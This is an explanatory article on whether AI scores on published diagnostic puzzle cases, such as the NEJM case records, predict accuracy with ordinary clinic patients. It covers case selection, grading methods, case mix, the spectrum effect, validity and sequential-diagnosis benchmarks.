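# Does accuracy on published diagnostic puzzle cases predict performance in routine clinical practice?

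## Published case records and how they became a test for diagnostic AI

A published case record is a medical journal's account of a real patient whose diagnosis doctors eventually established. Editors choose cases for their teaching value. The best-known series, the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, has appeared since October 1923 in the journal that became the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and it now includes more than 7,000 cases. Researchers have tested computer programs on these cases for decades, and since 2023 they have tested large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots.

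Diagnostic AI systems now name the right diagnosis in most of the published cases. The share they get right, their puzzle score, is easy to compute and to compare with a doctor's. It is harder to establish how well the score predicts performance in routine practice, which means the unselected patients of a clinic, emergency department or ward, many of whom have a common or minor condition or no disease at all. The answer depends first on what case records contain and how patients come to be included in them.

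### From conference to printed page

Each record comes from a live teaching exercise called the clinicopathological conference (CPC). In its present form, which Caruso describes in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, the patient's doctors present the case in detail, and an invited expert who had no part in the patient's care reasons through it in front of colleagues. The expert has only the medical history and preliminary test results, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*. From these, the expert builds a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and narrows it to the most likely one. The expert also names the test or procedure that would settle the diagnosis, as the hospital's magazine, Proto (2022), explains. Then the pathologist who read the biopsy, or the radiologist who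 read the decisive scan, gives the actual diagnosis.

The hospital's Russell Museum (2025) retells a case that shows the pattern. A 76-year-old woman had abdominal pain, constipation, weight loss and disorientation. Her high urinary porphyrins suggested acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease, and her doctors treated her for it for four days. But lead poisoning can cause the same findings. Her daughter in India had been giving her dietary supplements, thought to include traditional medicines that often contain lead, and a blood test found lead at more than 20 times the normal level. The record contains a misleading clue, a telling detail about the family and a decisive test, and a reader who thinks of lead has more or less solved the case.

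The printed version keeps the order of the conference. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes an opening section headed "Presentation of Case", then the expert's "Differential Diagnosis", then the follow-up tests and the final diagnosis. To test an AI system, researchers typically give it only the opening section, which is short. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of second opinions from AI, drew its 190 evaluation cases from a collection of 300 recent records, in which the median case description had 1,036 words.

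The conferences began in 1910 with patients who had died, because an autopsy was then the only way to be sure of the diagnosis. Later, biopsies, laboratory and genetic tests, and imaging confirmed the diagnosis instead. The main purpose was always to show the guest's reasoning. Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a 1960 collection of the cases, wrote that a logical and instructive analysis mattered more than pinpointing the diagnosis. He wrote that "it doesn't matter if the answer is wrong" if the right answer was nearly unattainable and the guest dealt well with the practical problems. AI researchers who later used the cases mostly scored whether the diagnosis was correct, which Castleman considered secondary.

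### How a patient gets into the series

Eric Rosenberg, the current editor, meets weekly with five deputies to choose a case. "Every case has to provide a fundamentally significant educational opportunity," he told Proto. The Russell Museum lists the kinds of cases that usually qualify: an unusual disease with a common presentation, an unusual disease that mimics a common one, an emerging disease, a new and ultra-rare disease, a hot topic, or "a very unusual case". Its example of the last is an 18-year-old professional athlete who swallowed a toothpick with a sandwich. The toothpick pierced his bowel and opened a channel into an artery, and doctors at three hospitals could not find the cause of his pain. The list does not include common diseases running their usual course, from which physicians would learn little.

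By 2002, the cases were skewed enough towards rare conditions to worry Nancy Lee Harris, the editor at the time. Laboratory tests and imaging had made straightforward conditions much easier to spot, and many of the patients at the conferences were now "zebras", people with rare problems that few physicians would ever see. Harris responded by adding treatment cases, in which the discussant already knows the diagnosis and must plan the treatment. Researchers testing diagnostic AI generally leave these cases out, so the change does little to make their test sets more typical.

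Cases have to be solvable because of the conference's format more than any stated policy. The conference ends with a pathologist announcing the diagnosis, so there must be one, and the guest needs a fair chance of reaching it from the presentation. Proto mentions a single case published without a diagnosis. The patient had too many red blood cells and acute kidney failure, and readers elsewhere wrote in about similar patients of their own. The condition turned out to be a new disease, now called TEMPI syndrome.

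Researchers then filter the published cases again. *AI Consilium* started with 310 records and dropped ten that had no definitive diagnosis or were too long for the model to process. Buckley and colleagues started with all 409 conferences published between January 2015 and February 2025 and kept the 377 that had a differential diagnosis section. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, assembled 1,000 NEJM cases and left out every patient who could not speak to a doctor on arrival, such as those who were comatose or on a ventilator. Each exclusion makes sense for its study, but after both editors and researchers have selected cases, nearly all the remaining patients have a definite disease, usually an uncommon one or a common one with an unusual presentation, and a diagnosis that has already been proved.

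The published cases are very different from a clinic's usual caseload. Buckley and colleagues counted 4,009 different diagnoses among 7,102 cases, an average of fewer than two cases per diagnosis. The cases are also hard for people. The journal runs an online quiz in which readers choose among six possible diagnoses for a forthcoming case. In *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, Litwin and Parente (2026) looked at 20 of these quizzes and found that the share of readers who answered correctly ranged from 9% to 63%. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so the clues in the hardest cases misled readers.

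### Early computers on the same cases

Published case records interested physicians and computing pioneers in the late 1950s. In 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published the founding paper in *Science*, which tried to describe how physicians reason in terms of symbolic logic, probability and the value of outcomes. They were among the first to propose using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, for diagnosis. The conferences suited this work because they set out an expert's reasoning in full, along with the correct diagnosis, and some people who studied them imagined that computers could one day solve the cases.

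INTERNIST-I, which a group at the University of Pittsburgh began building in 1972, was a serious attempt at a diagnostic computer. For each disease, it stored how often patients have a given finding and an "evoking strength", a number for how strongly the finding suggests the disease. Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers described the system in NEJM in 1982, and Buckley and colleagues count it among several generations of medical AI that researchers have tested on the journal's case conferences. Commercial programs called differential diagnosis generators came later. In a 2022 evaluation of two of them, again on NEJM conferences, Fritz and colleagues credited them with the correct diagnosis in 58% to 68% of cases. So programs achieved respectable scores on puzzle cases before language models did, but these older programs never had a large effect on everyday diagnosis.

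### How graders mark an answer

The simplest measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the system ranks the confirmed diagnosis first. Top-k accuracy is more lenient, requiring only that the diagnosis appear among the first k entries, where k is often ten. A third measure, from a 2012 evaluation by William Bond and colleagues, grades the whole list on a scale from 0 to 5 that skips 1. A list scores 5 if it includes the actual diagnosis, 4 for something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing on it comes close.

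An invented case shows how far these can diverge. A sheep farmer has had fever for three months, has lost weight and has a new heart murmur, yet ordinary blood cultures grow nothing. The confirmed diagnosis is Q fever endocarditis, an infection of a heart valve with a bacterium that farm animals carry. Three systems each offer ten diagnoses:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
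| Ranked first | Q fever endocarditis | Lymphoma | *Bartonella* endocarditis |
| Q fever endocarditis elsewhere on the list? | – | Yes, in seventh place | No |
| Top-1 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Top-10 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Bond score | 5 | 5 | 4 |

System C names the right organ and type of infection but the wrong bacterium, which a grader would probably call very close. System B ranks a cancer first and the true disease seventh, which earns it full marks on two of the three measures. None of the measures shows whether B or C would be more useful to the farmer's doctor.

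In real data too, the same set of answers can produce several different headline figures. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the text of 70 conferences from 2021 and 2022, after excluding ten others that were too long or posed no diagnostic dilemma. GPT-4 ranked the confirmed diagnosis first in 39% of cases and included it somewhere on its list, which averaged nine entries, in 64%. Its mean Bond score was 4.2 out of 5, and its median was 5.

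Graders also disagree with one another. The two physicians who scored GPT-4's lists gave the same Bond score in 66% of cases, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Larger studies use another language model to grade the lists. Buckley and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which matched physicians' earlier verdicts on 86% of 1,467 lists. That is accurate enough to distinguish a strong system from a weak one, but a lead of two or three points is little evidence that one system is better than another.

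### The scores so far

CPC-Bench, which Buckley and colleagues built from the series, is the most thorough attempt to measure AI on these cases. Some of its ten tasks use the text of the presentation, such as producing a differential diagnosis or choosing the next test. Others involve interpreting images or finding the right citation for a clinical claim. The central task is to rank ten possible diagnoses for each of 377 cases. OpenAI's o3 ranked the confirmed diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in the top ten in 84%. The top-ten figure was 78% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69% for Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet and 44% for the much older GPT-3.5. o3's choice of next test was appropriate in 98% of cases, according to an automated grader that physicians had validated. When o3 was given only the images and tables, its score for ranking the confirmed diagnosis first fell to 19%.

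Some of these cases and their answers may have been in the models' training data. Buckley and colleagues found that each model performed similarly on cases from before and after its training cutoff, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the score.

Comparing o3 with physicians is harder. Twenty internists with free use of electronic search scored 24% top-1 and 45% top-10, but on 302 cases in an earlier study. The invited discussants do far better. Buckley and colleagues put them at 86% and o3 at 87% on cases from the 2000s and 2010s. Since 87% is well above o3's 60% top-1 score, the historical comparison probably used a more lenient scoring rule, and the two sets of percentages should not be compared directly. The safest reading is that o3 clearly beat general internists and roughly equalled the specialists the hospital invites.

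Microsoft developed its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, alongside a set of 304 NEJM conferences rewritten as stepwise encounters, in which the system has to request findings. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports 83% accuracy on complex simulated cases, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 312 Case Records under a stricter rule. The model must commit to one primary diagnosis, and a case counts only if that diagnosis is correct and the answer makes no unsupported diagnostic claims. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall index score, 49.1 out of 100. That score averages five benchmarks, only one of which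 uses case records, so it does not show a decline from o3's 60%.

### Five steps from a puzzle score to a patient's benefit

Kanjee and colleagues called the conferences "diagnostic puzzles" and asked for studies with data from real patient encounters. *AI Consilium* carries a similar warning against reading its results as performance in routine practice. Neither caution shows that the scores fail to carry over. To get from a high puzzle score to the claim that a system would help ordinary patients, five things have to hold:

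1. Puzzles to common cases. Skill at recognising rare or disguised disease has to come with skill on the usual mix of patients, including those with nothing seriously wrong.

2. Record to patient. A system that reads a finished account well has to cope when nobody has yet gathered and sorted the findings. Ravenda and colleagues found that every model they tested lost accuracy when it had to ask for them.

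3. Label to probability. Naming the right disease has to go with a sound estimate of how likely it is, so that conditions a system rates at 20% turn up in about one patient in five.

4. Label to decision. The diagnosis has to lead to the right choices about how urgently the patient needs care, which tests to order and what treatment to give. Sometimes those choices come before anyone knows the diagnosis.

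5. Decision to benefit. Better advice has to reach a doctor or patient who acts on it, and the action has to leave the patient better off than the care they would otherwise have had.

A system can pass one of these steps and fail the next. A trial that measured patients' health directly would make the earlier steps matter much less, because it would test them all at once.

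## What it means for a score to predict, and why the mix of cases matters

Saying that a puzzle score predicts clinical performance can mean three things. A hospital manager who reads that o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of NEJM conferences might expect it to be right about 60% of the time on the hospital's own patients. The manager might instead expect only that systems with higher puzzle scores will also do better on those patients. Or, since o3 outscored general internists on the puzzles, the manager might expect it to outperform internists in the clinic. These claims concern the level of accuracy, the ranking of systems, and the comparison with doctors, and each can be true while another is false.

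Suppose every system scores 20 points higher in the clinic than on puzzles, because clinic cases are easier. Puzzle scores would then understate every system's clinical accuracy but still rank the systems correctly. Suppose also that doctors score 50 points higher in the clinic, because they trained on common diseases and see them daily. A system that beat the doctors by 25 points on puzzles would then score 5 points below them in the clinic.

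### Accuracy as a weighted average

All three claims depend on case mix, the proportions in which kinds of patient and disease occur. On any set of cases,

accuracy = (share of kind 1 × accuracy on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × accuracy on kind 2) + …

with one term for each kind of case and shares that add up to 1. This is plain arithmetic, and it holds however one sorts the cases, provided each case goes into exactly one kind. It separates what a system can do from what somebody chose to test it on, which a single score runs together.

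An invented example divides cases into four kinds. The first is a common disease with typical symptoms, such as a bladder infection that causes burning and frequent urination. The second is a common disease with atypical symptoms, such as the same infection in a frail patient whose only symptom is confusion. The third is a dangerous mimic, a serious disease that looks like a minor one, such as a bleed in the brain that looks like migraine. The fourth is a rare disease, such as the farmer's Q fever endocarditis. The table shows each kind's share of a puzzle set and of a clinic's visits, and the accuracy of two AI systems and a general physician on each kind.

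| | Share of puzzles | Share of clinic visits | System A | System B | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, typical | 5% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| Common, atypical | 20% | 15% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Dangerous mimic | 15% | 4% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Rare | 60% | 1% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| **Accuracy on puzzles** | | | 82.5% | 67.8% | 44.8% |
| **Accuracy in the clinic** | | | 78.2% | 91.1% | 92.2% |

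A's puzzle score, for instance, is 0.05 × 80 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.60 × 90 = 82.5. A scores almost 15 points higher than B on the puzzles and almost 13 points lower in the clinic, though neither system has changed. A is better only at rare diseases, which make up 60% of the puzzles but 1% of clinic visits. If the other three kinds of case kept their clinic proportions relative to one another, rare diseases would have to make up about 31% of visits for A to match B.

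A's puzzle score is within five points of its clinic accuracy, but B's is 23 points below its clinic accuracy. Someone who checked only A would have concluded that puzzle scores are close to clinic accuracy in general.

Comparisons with doctors are especially sensitive to case mix because doctors divide the work among themselves. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the study behind Microsoft's MAI-DxO, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. The physicians averaged 20% on the NEJM cases without search engines or other outside help. Nori and colleagues point out that no single doctor could master the full range of such cases, and that a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The result is good evidence of how generalists perform when they handle specialists' cases alone, which they don't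 normally do.

Real AI systems can also rank differently on different kinds of cases. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, scored ten systems on two sets of Chinese-language cases. One set had 852 short scenarios that state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. The other had 365 laboratory reports from real patients, with little context and no stated problem. OpenEvidence, an AI tool built for medicine, ranked seventh on the scenarios and first on the reports, while Qwen3.8-Max, a general-purpose model, fell from third to ninth. The rank correlation between the two sets, which is 1 when two orderings match and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.19.

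Ten systems are too few to estimate that number precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the two orderings could agree fairly well or tend to reverse each other. The sets also differ in format and grading as well as in case mix, and neither consists of puzzles. In addition, the researchers used OpenEvidence through its website rather than under the conditions they set for the other systems. The study does show that a ranking on tidy cases needs to be checked on untidy ones before anyone relies on it there.

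### What the missing cases leave open

The example assumes that somebody has measured accuracy on every kind of case, but a puzzle set does not contain every kind. Suppose 80% of a clinic's visits are of kinds that never appear in the set, and the system is right in 85% of the rest. Those visits contribute 0.20 × 85 = 17 points to overall accuracy, and the missing kinds contribute anything from 0 to 80. Routine accuracy therefore lies somewhere between 17% and 97%. The range is 80 points wide because the set leaves out 80% of visits, so adding more puzzles of the same kinds will not narrow it.

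Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the system would be 85% accurate if the tested kinds of cases occurred in the same proportions as in the clinic. A published score is based on the proportions in the journal.

An 80% gap is more plausible than it may sound. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 cases involved a patient who was healthy or had a benign condition. Broader test sets also have large gaps. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,707 health questions from six public benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. These benchmarks cover questions that patients and other members of the public ask, a much wider range than case conferences. Managing a chronic disease was the aim of 5.5% of the questions, while chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits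 in a US survey of doctors' offices. For preventive care, the figures were 2.7% and 23%. Not all of those visits pose a diagnostic question, so the percentages cannot be converted directly into a bound on diagnostic accuracy. But Rajkomar and colleagues conclude, consistent with the arithmetic, that the benchmarks provide no evidence on whether models do worse on the neglected kinds of question.

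Narrowing the range requires either measuring accuracy on the missing kinds of case or assuming something about it. The usual assumption is that the missing cases are easier, so the system must be at least as accurate on them as on the test cases. This assumption, not the puzzle data, raises the bottom of the range from 17% to 85%, so the range becomes 85% to 97%.

Measuring accuracy on the missing kinds of visits is not especially burdensome. Suppose the system is right in 180 of 200 randomly sampled visits of these kinds. Its accuracy on them is then probably between 86% and 94%. If the 85% on the other kinds is exact, its routine accuracy is probably between about 86% and 92%. The manager would learn more about routine accuracy from those 200 visits than from another thousand conferences.

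### The spectrum effect

In principle, a hospital could estimate a system's accuracy on its own patients by taking the system's published accuracy on each kind of case and weighting it by how often the hospital sees that kind. This works only if the system is as accurate on each kind of case at the hospital as it was in the published test, and decades of research on medical tests give reason to doubt that.

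Researchers describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Both can change with the mix of patients tested. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein examined why so many tests had turned out to be worthless after promising early results. One reason they gave was that the early studies had included too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, which made the tests look better than they were.

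This is now called the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how it arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests make most of their errors on people near the borderline. A test's measured accuracy therefore depends on how many such people are in the study. For example, a pregnancy test would look excellent among women at an antenatal clinic and the friends who came with them, but worse in the wider community, where some women are only days into a pregnancy.

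A test's accuracy can differ greatly between groups of patients. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), Lachs and colleagues followed 366 adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors had ordered urine tests for a possible infection. Each doctor estimated how likely an infection was before seeing any results. A dipstick test detected 92% of infections among the 107 patients whom the doctors thought more likely than not to be infected, many of whom had classic symptoms. The same test detected 56% of infections among the other 259, though that estimate is imprecise.

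Reweighting by how common a disease is would not fix this, because a test's accuracy can differ between populations where the disease is equally common. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test in two populations, in each of which 20% of people had the disease. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the population where many people were near the borderline, compared with 98% and 99% where the sick and the well formed two clearly separate groups.

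Not every test behaves this way. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found accuracy varied significantly with prevalence in about a third of them. In cancer detection, though, *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer* (2019) attributes the failure of the vast majority of initially promising tests to this effect. Researchers had developed them in groups where cancer was common, and the tests did not perform well enough in the populations that would eventually use them.

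*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a University of California, San Francisco text, describes the typical faulty study as one that compares patients whose disease status is more clear-cut than in practice, which makes the test look better than it is. Journal editors choose puzzle cases in nearly the opposite way. They pick patients whose disease was hard to recognise, which should make a system look worse than it would in a clinic. But puzzle sets also leave out people with nothing seriously wrong, so they cannot show how often a system raises a false alarm, and that omission makes the system look better. The puzzles alone cannot show which effect is larger.

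Cases of the same kind also vary in how many telling findings they show. The farmer with Q fever endocarditis had several by the third month, but in the first week would have had a fever and perhaps a headache. Both presentations count as "rare disease", yet a system that gets 90% of cases like the later one right might get very few like the earlier one. In the example, A's accuracy on rare disease might therefore also be lower than 90% in the clinic.

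An estimate from a narrow group is still valid for that group, which is why *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) prefers the word "effect" to "bias". Likewise, a puzzle score is a fair estimate of how a system will do on further cases that the same editors choose and write up in the same way.

### Construct and criterion validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and depression, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their terms. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing so in medicine. A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test. For a depression questionnaire, that outcome might be a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and for a diagnostic benchmark it would be accuracy on real patients. A test has construct validity if differences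 in scores reflect differences in the ability it is supposed to measure, such as diagnostic reasoning. It has content validity if its questions represent the whole subject, so a set of puzzle cases lacks content validity if it is meant to cover ordinary medicine. Modern theorists treat all of these as evidence for construct validity in a broad sense, but the narrower meanings are more useful here.

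Puzzle scores could be an excellent measure of the ability to recognise unusual disease from a full written account, and still be a poor guide to performance in a clinic that rarely calls for that ability. They could also track clinic accuracy closely while measuring little more than memory for rare syndromes, if each new generation of models improved at everything. That correlation would be useful to a buyer while it lasted, but it could break as soon as a developer trained a model specifically to do well on case conferences.

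Alaa and colleagues ran a small test of criterion validity, using exam questions instead of puzzles. They identified the drug or diagnosis that correctly answered each question in MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. They then found ten real patients whose doctor's assessment and plan included the same drug or diagnosis, and asked the models about those patients' notes. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions and 28% of the real cases right. Meta's Llama 3 got 54% and 48%, which placed it sixth of seven models on the exam and first on the real notes. Across all seven models, the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

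GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 29% of the real cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly, barely more than the 28% it diagnosed correctly overall. Answering an exam question about a disease correctly therefore barely predicted whether GPT-4 would correctly diagnose a real patient with that disease.

These models are several generations old, and Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. GPT-4 often failed to answer when given real notes, so part of its drop may reflect a tendency not to answer more than a lack of knowledge. Only the exam provided a list of answers to choose from. Matching cases by a shared drug or diagnosis is also imprecise. The percentages are little guide to how current systems perform, but the method would work just as well with case conferences and current models.

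The choice of criterion matters as much as the choice of test. A hospital that plans to have patients use a system needs a different criterion from a hospital that wants to know how the system performs alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which members of the public used models to work through medical scenarios. It compared their results with the same models' scores on relevant MedQA questions. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

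Developers often don't supply this sort of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks of all kinds, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, according to the summary in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). For medical benchmarks, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) proposes a scale for rating evidence of a link with clinical performance. A benchmark gets 0 if its developers never mention the link, 1 if they discuss it without data, and 2 if they present at least preliminary evidence, such as a small clinical validation.

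### Does solving hard cases imply solving easy ones?

A natural objection is that a system able to diagnose Q fever endocarditis can surely diagnose a bladder infection. There is a good argument for this. To rank a rare disease first, a system has to reject the common explanations, which requires knowing what the common diseases look like. A puzzle about a rare disease that resembles a common one therefore partly tests whether the system can tell that the findings don't fit the common one. The inference also usually holds for doctors, since specialists who excel at case conferences are rarely incompetent in a clinic.

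But those specialists had treated ordinary patients for years before being invited to a conference. That experience makes them good in the clinic, and their success on the puzzle is a sign of it. Examiners refined licensing exams over decades by watching how people perform, and Alaa and colleagues similarly argue that there is no compelling reason to assume the same exam means the same thing for a language model.

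Another problem with the reply is that some ordinary cases are a different task from the puzzles, not an easier version of the same one. Often the right answer in a clinic is that the patient has a virus and will recover, or that the cause is unclear and finding it can safely wait two weeks. Those are almost never the right answers at a case conference. A system that leans towards unusual diseases therefore scores better on the puzzles but would make more mistakes in the clinic, where those diseases are much rarer.

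Even if the reply is correct and skill on hard cases guarantees at least equal skill on easy ones, the system with the higher puzzle score may still do worse in the clinic. Suppose System A scores 90% on every kind of case, matching its accuracy on rare disease. Its clinic accuracy rises to 90%, still below B's 91.1%, while its lead on the puzzles grows to 22 points. This can happen because the guarantee sets only a minimum for each system's accuracy on easier cases, and the system with the lower puzzle score may exceed its own minimum by more.

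*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against the reply. It describes language models as having saturated tests built on complex diagnostic mysteries, meaning that the scores have little room left to rise. Its own benchmark uses 100 cases based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Following the models' advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

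This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Most of the patients were not acutely ill, but their doctors had found their problems puzzling enough to ask for help, and Wu and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to straightforward visits. They also graded the whole plan of care, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up, which a model could make even if it named every disease correctly.

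A second result in the study is more relevant here. For each case, specialists picked ten changes to the description that didn't affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, and every model did worse on the changed versions. Success on a case therefore depends on more than a grasp of the medicine. This makes success on a difficult case a less reliable sign that a model will succeed on a simpler one, particularly when the simpler one contains more irrelevant detail.

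A system that can diagnose hard cases can presumably diagnose easier ones, so a system with a high puzzle score is unlikely to have very low accuracy on typical cases of common disease. This argument is much weaker for patients with no disease, for early or cluttered presentations, and for choosing between systems.

### The case for more rare cases

Some researchers want benchmarks to be less like routine practice. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most radiology datasets follow the natural frequency of disease, so a model can reach high overall accuracy while consistently missing uncommon conditions, where radiologists often add the most value. The paper therefore calls for special sets of rare cases and for minimum standards on the most serious conditions, whatever the model's overall accuracy.

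The weighted average supports their argument. If System B missed every rare disease it saw, its clinic accuracy would fall only from 91.1% to 90.5%, a change that would be hard to detect in an ordinary evaluation. Researchers would need about 10,000 consecutive visits to collect 100 patients with rare diseases from this clinic, whereas a journal may have already gathered such patients.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, though a missed brain bleed is far worse than a missed cold. Weighting each term of the formula by harm can correct for this. In the example, A makes more mistakes than B on every kind of case except rare disease, so A becomes the better choice for the clinic only if missing a rare disease counts for about 44 times as much as any other miss. That weight is defensible if the rare disease is fatal without treatment and curable with it, and the other condition is a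 cold that gets better anyway, but it isn't defensible for most pairs of conditions.

Including more rare cases conflicts with including more ordinary ones only if accuracy must be reported as a single score. If developers published accuracy separately for each kind of case, each hospital could weight the results by its own case mix and its own view of the harms. With figures like those in the example, a hospital might use System B for all its patients and add System A only for those whose illness remained unexplained after the usual tests. Those patients resemble the journal's cases far more than the clinic's other patients do, so a puzzle score is a much better guide to how accurately a system will diagnose them.

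## How a written case differs from a patient

Each of the journal's cases is a thousand-word summary of a patient with a rare disease. Doctors produced it by deciding which questions to ask, which tests to order, which results to report and when to stop looking. An AI system that reads the summary benefits from those decisions, which still have to be made when a patient arrives at a clinic. Its puzzle score may therefore overstate how well it would diagnose the same patient in person, even if the clinic saw only patients with these rare diseases.

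### What the doctors have already done

The sheep farmer with Q fever endocarditis might tell a doctor only about tiredness and a fever that comes and goes. Someone then has to ask about the farmer's work, notice the weight loss, hear the murmur, send blood cultures and keep looking for a cause when the cultures grow nothing. A case record puts all these findings in one paragraph and leaves out many of the normal results and most of the other things the farmer mentioned, such as a sore knee.

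The reader of a case record also knows that the illness was diagnosed and that an editor found it interesting. This makes Q fever a reasonable first guess when the record describes a fever, although it would be a poor first guess for a feverish patient in a doctor's waiting room.

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, a revised version of the CPC-Bench paper, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) measured how much models benefit from one kind of selected information, explicitly normal findings such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. Patients don't volunteer such facts, so a record that includes one shows that a doctor had a particular disease in mind and checked for it. The researchers labelled the key findings in each case as abnormal or explicitly normal. When they removed the explicitly normal ones, the models' top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 to 3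 points on average.

So the models' scores do not come mainly from the doctors' negative findings. But abnormal findings also reveal what the doctors thought to check, and the researchers left those in. In the lead poisoning case, the high urinary porphyrins are a clue in themselves, and they also show that a doctor thought to measure porphyrins, which is rarely done for patients with abdominal pain. Removing normal findings also makes a record shorter and cleaner, whereas a real chart is longer and messier than the published account, so the experiment did not measure how models cope with the extra material.

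Another CPC-Bench task gives a better idea of how much the doctors' work helps a model. Buckley and colleagues divided each presentation into events, such as the patient's months at home before admission, and revealed them one at a time. After the first event, o3's list of ten diagnoses included the right one in 27% of cases, compared with 84% when it had the whole presentation. The older GPT-4o did almost as well as o3 after the first event, at 24%, but gained only 15 points by the fifth event while o3 gained 28. Most of o3's lead therefore came from making better use of findings that doctors had gathered.

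### Making the system ask

Researchers have tried to restore the search for information by hiding most of the case and making the system request it. In an early version, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager and colleagues simulated emergency patients with abdominal pain. At each turn, the model could ask for a physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan, or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan. In *DxDirector*, the model starts with only the patient's main complaint, and GPT-4o plays the physician who carries out its requests. According to *MTDiag* (2026), earlier experiments of this kind show that models with near-perfect scores on static tests do much worse when they have to ask for the information over several turns.

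For puzzle cases, the best-known design is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which Nori and colleagues built from their 304 NEJM conferences. A language model called the gatekeeper stands between the diagnostician, human or AI, and the case record. An encounter runs as follows:

1. The diagnostician reads an opening of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, whose symptoms did not improve with antimicrobial drugs.

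2. The diagnostician then asks questions, orders tests or gives a final diagnosis. There is only one chance to give the diagnosis.

3. The gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, has the whole record, including the answer. It returns only what the diagnostician requested, without interpreting it, and turns down vague requests. It releases a result that would give the disease away only when the diagnostician orders the exact test that produces it.

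4. If the diagnostician orders a test that the record does not mention, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case, and gives no sign that the result is invented.

5. Other models add up the cost of the visits and tests and grade the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, which means that any error is too small to change the patient's treatment much.

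In the fourth step, the gatekeeper invents results that the record lacks. Nori and colleagues added this step after pilot studies in which the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" instead. Doctors and models could infer from that answer that they had strayed from the path the real doctors took, which discouraged other reasonable approaches. Inventing results removes that clue, but the gatekeeper model has access to the diagnosis, so its responses could hint at it. Physicians therefore checked 508 responses, real and invented, for hints. They flagged eight as potential problems and, after discussing them, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. They could not check whether the invented results were true, since nobody had done the tests.

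In one of the cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by swallowing hand sanitiser. o3 on its own proposed a reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of care. A question from Microsoft's MAI-DxO about hand sanitiser led the patient to admit drinking it. A blood test supported the admission, and the care cost $795 in total. A written case would not test whether the reader thought to ask, as this format does, because it would either include the admission or deliberately omit it.

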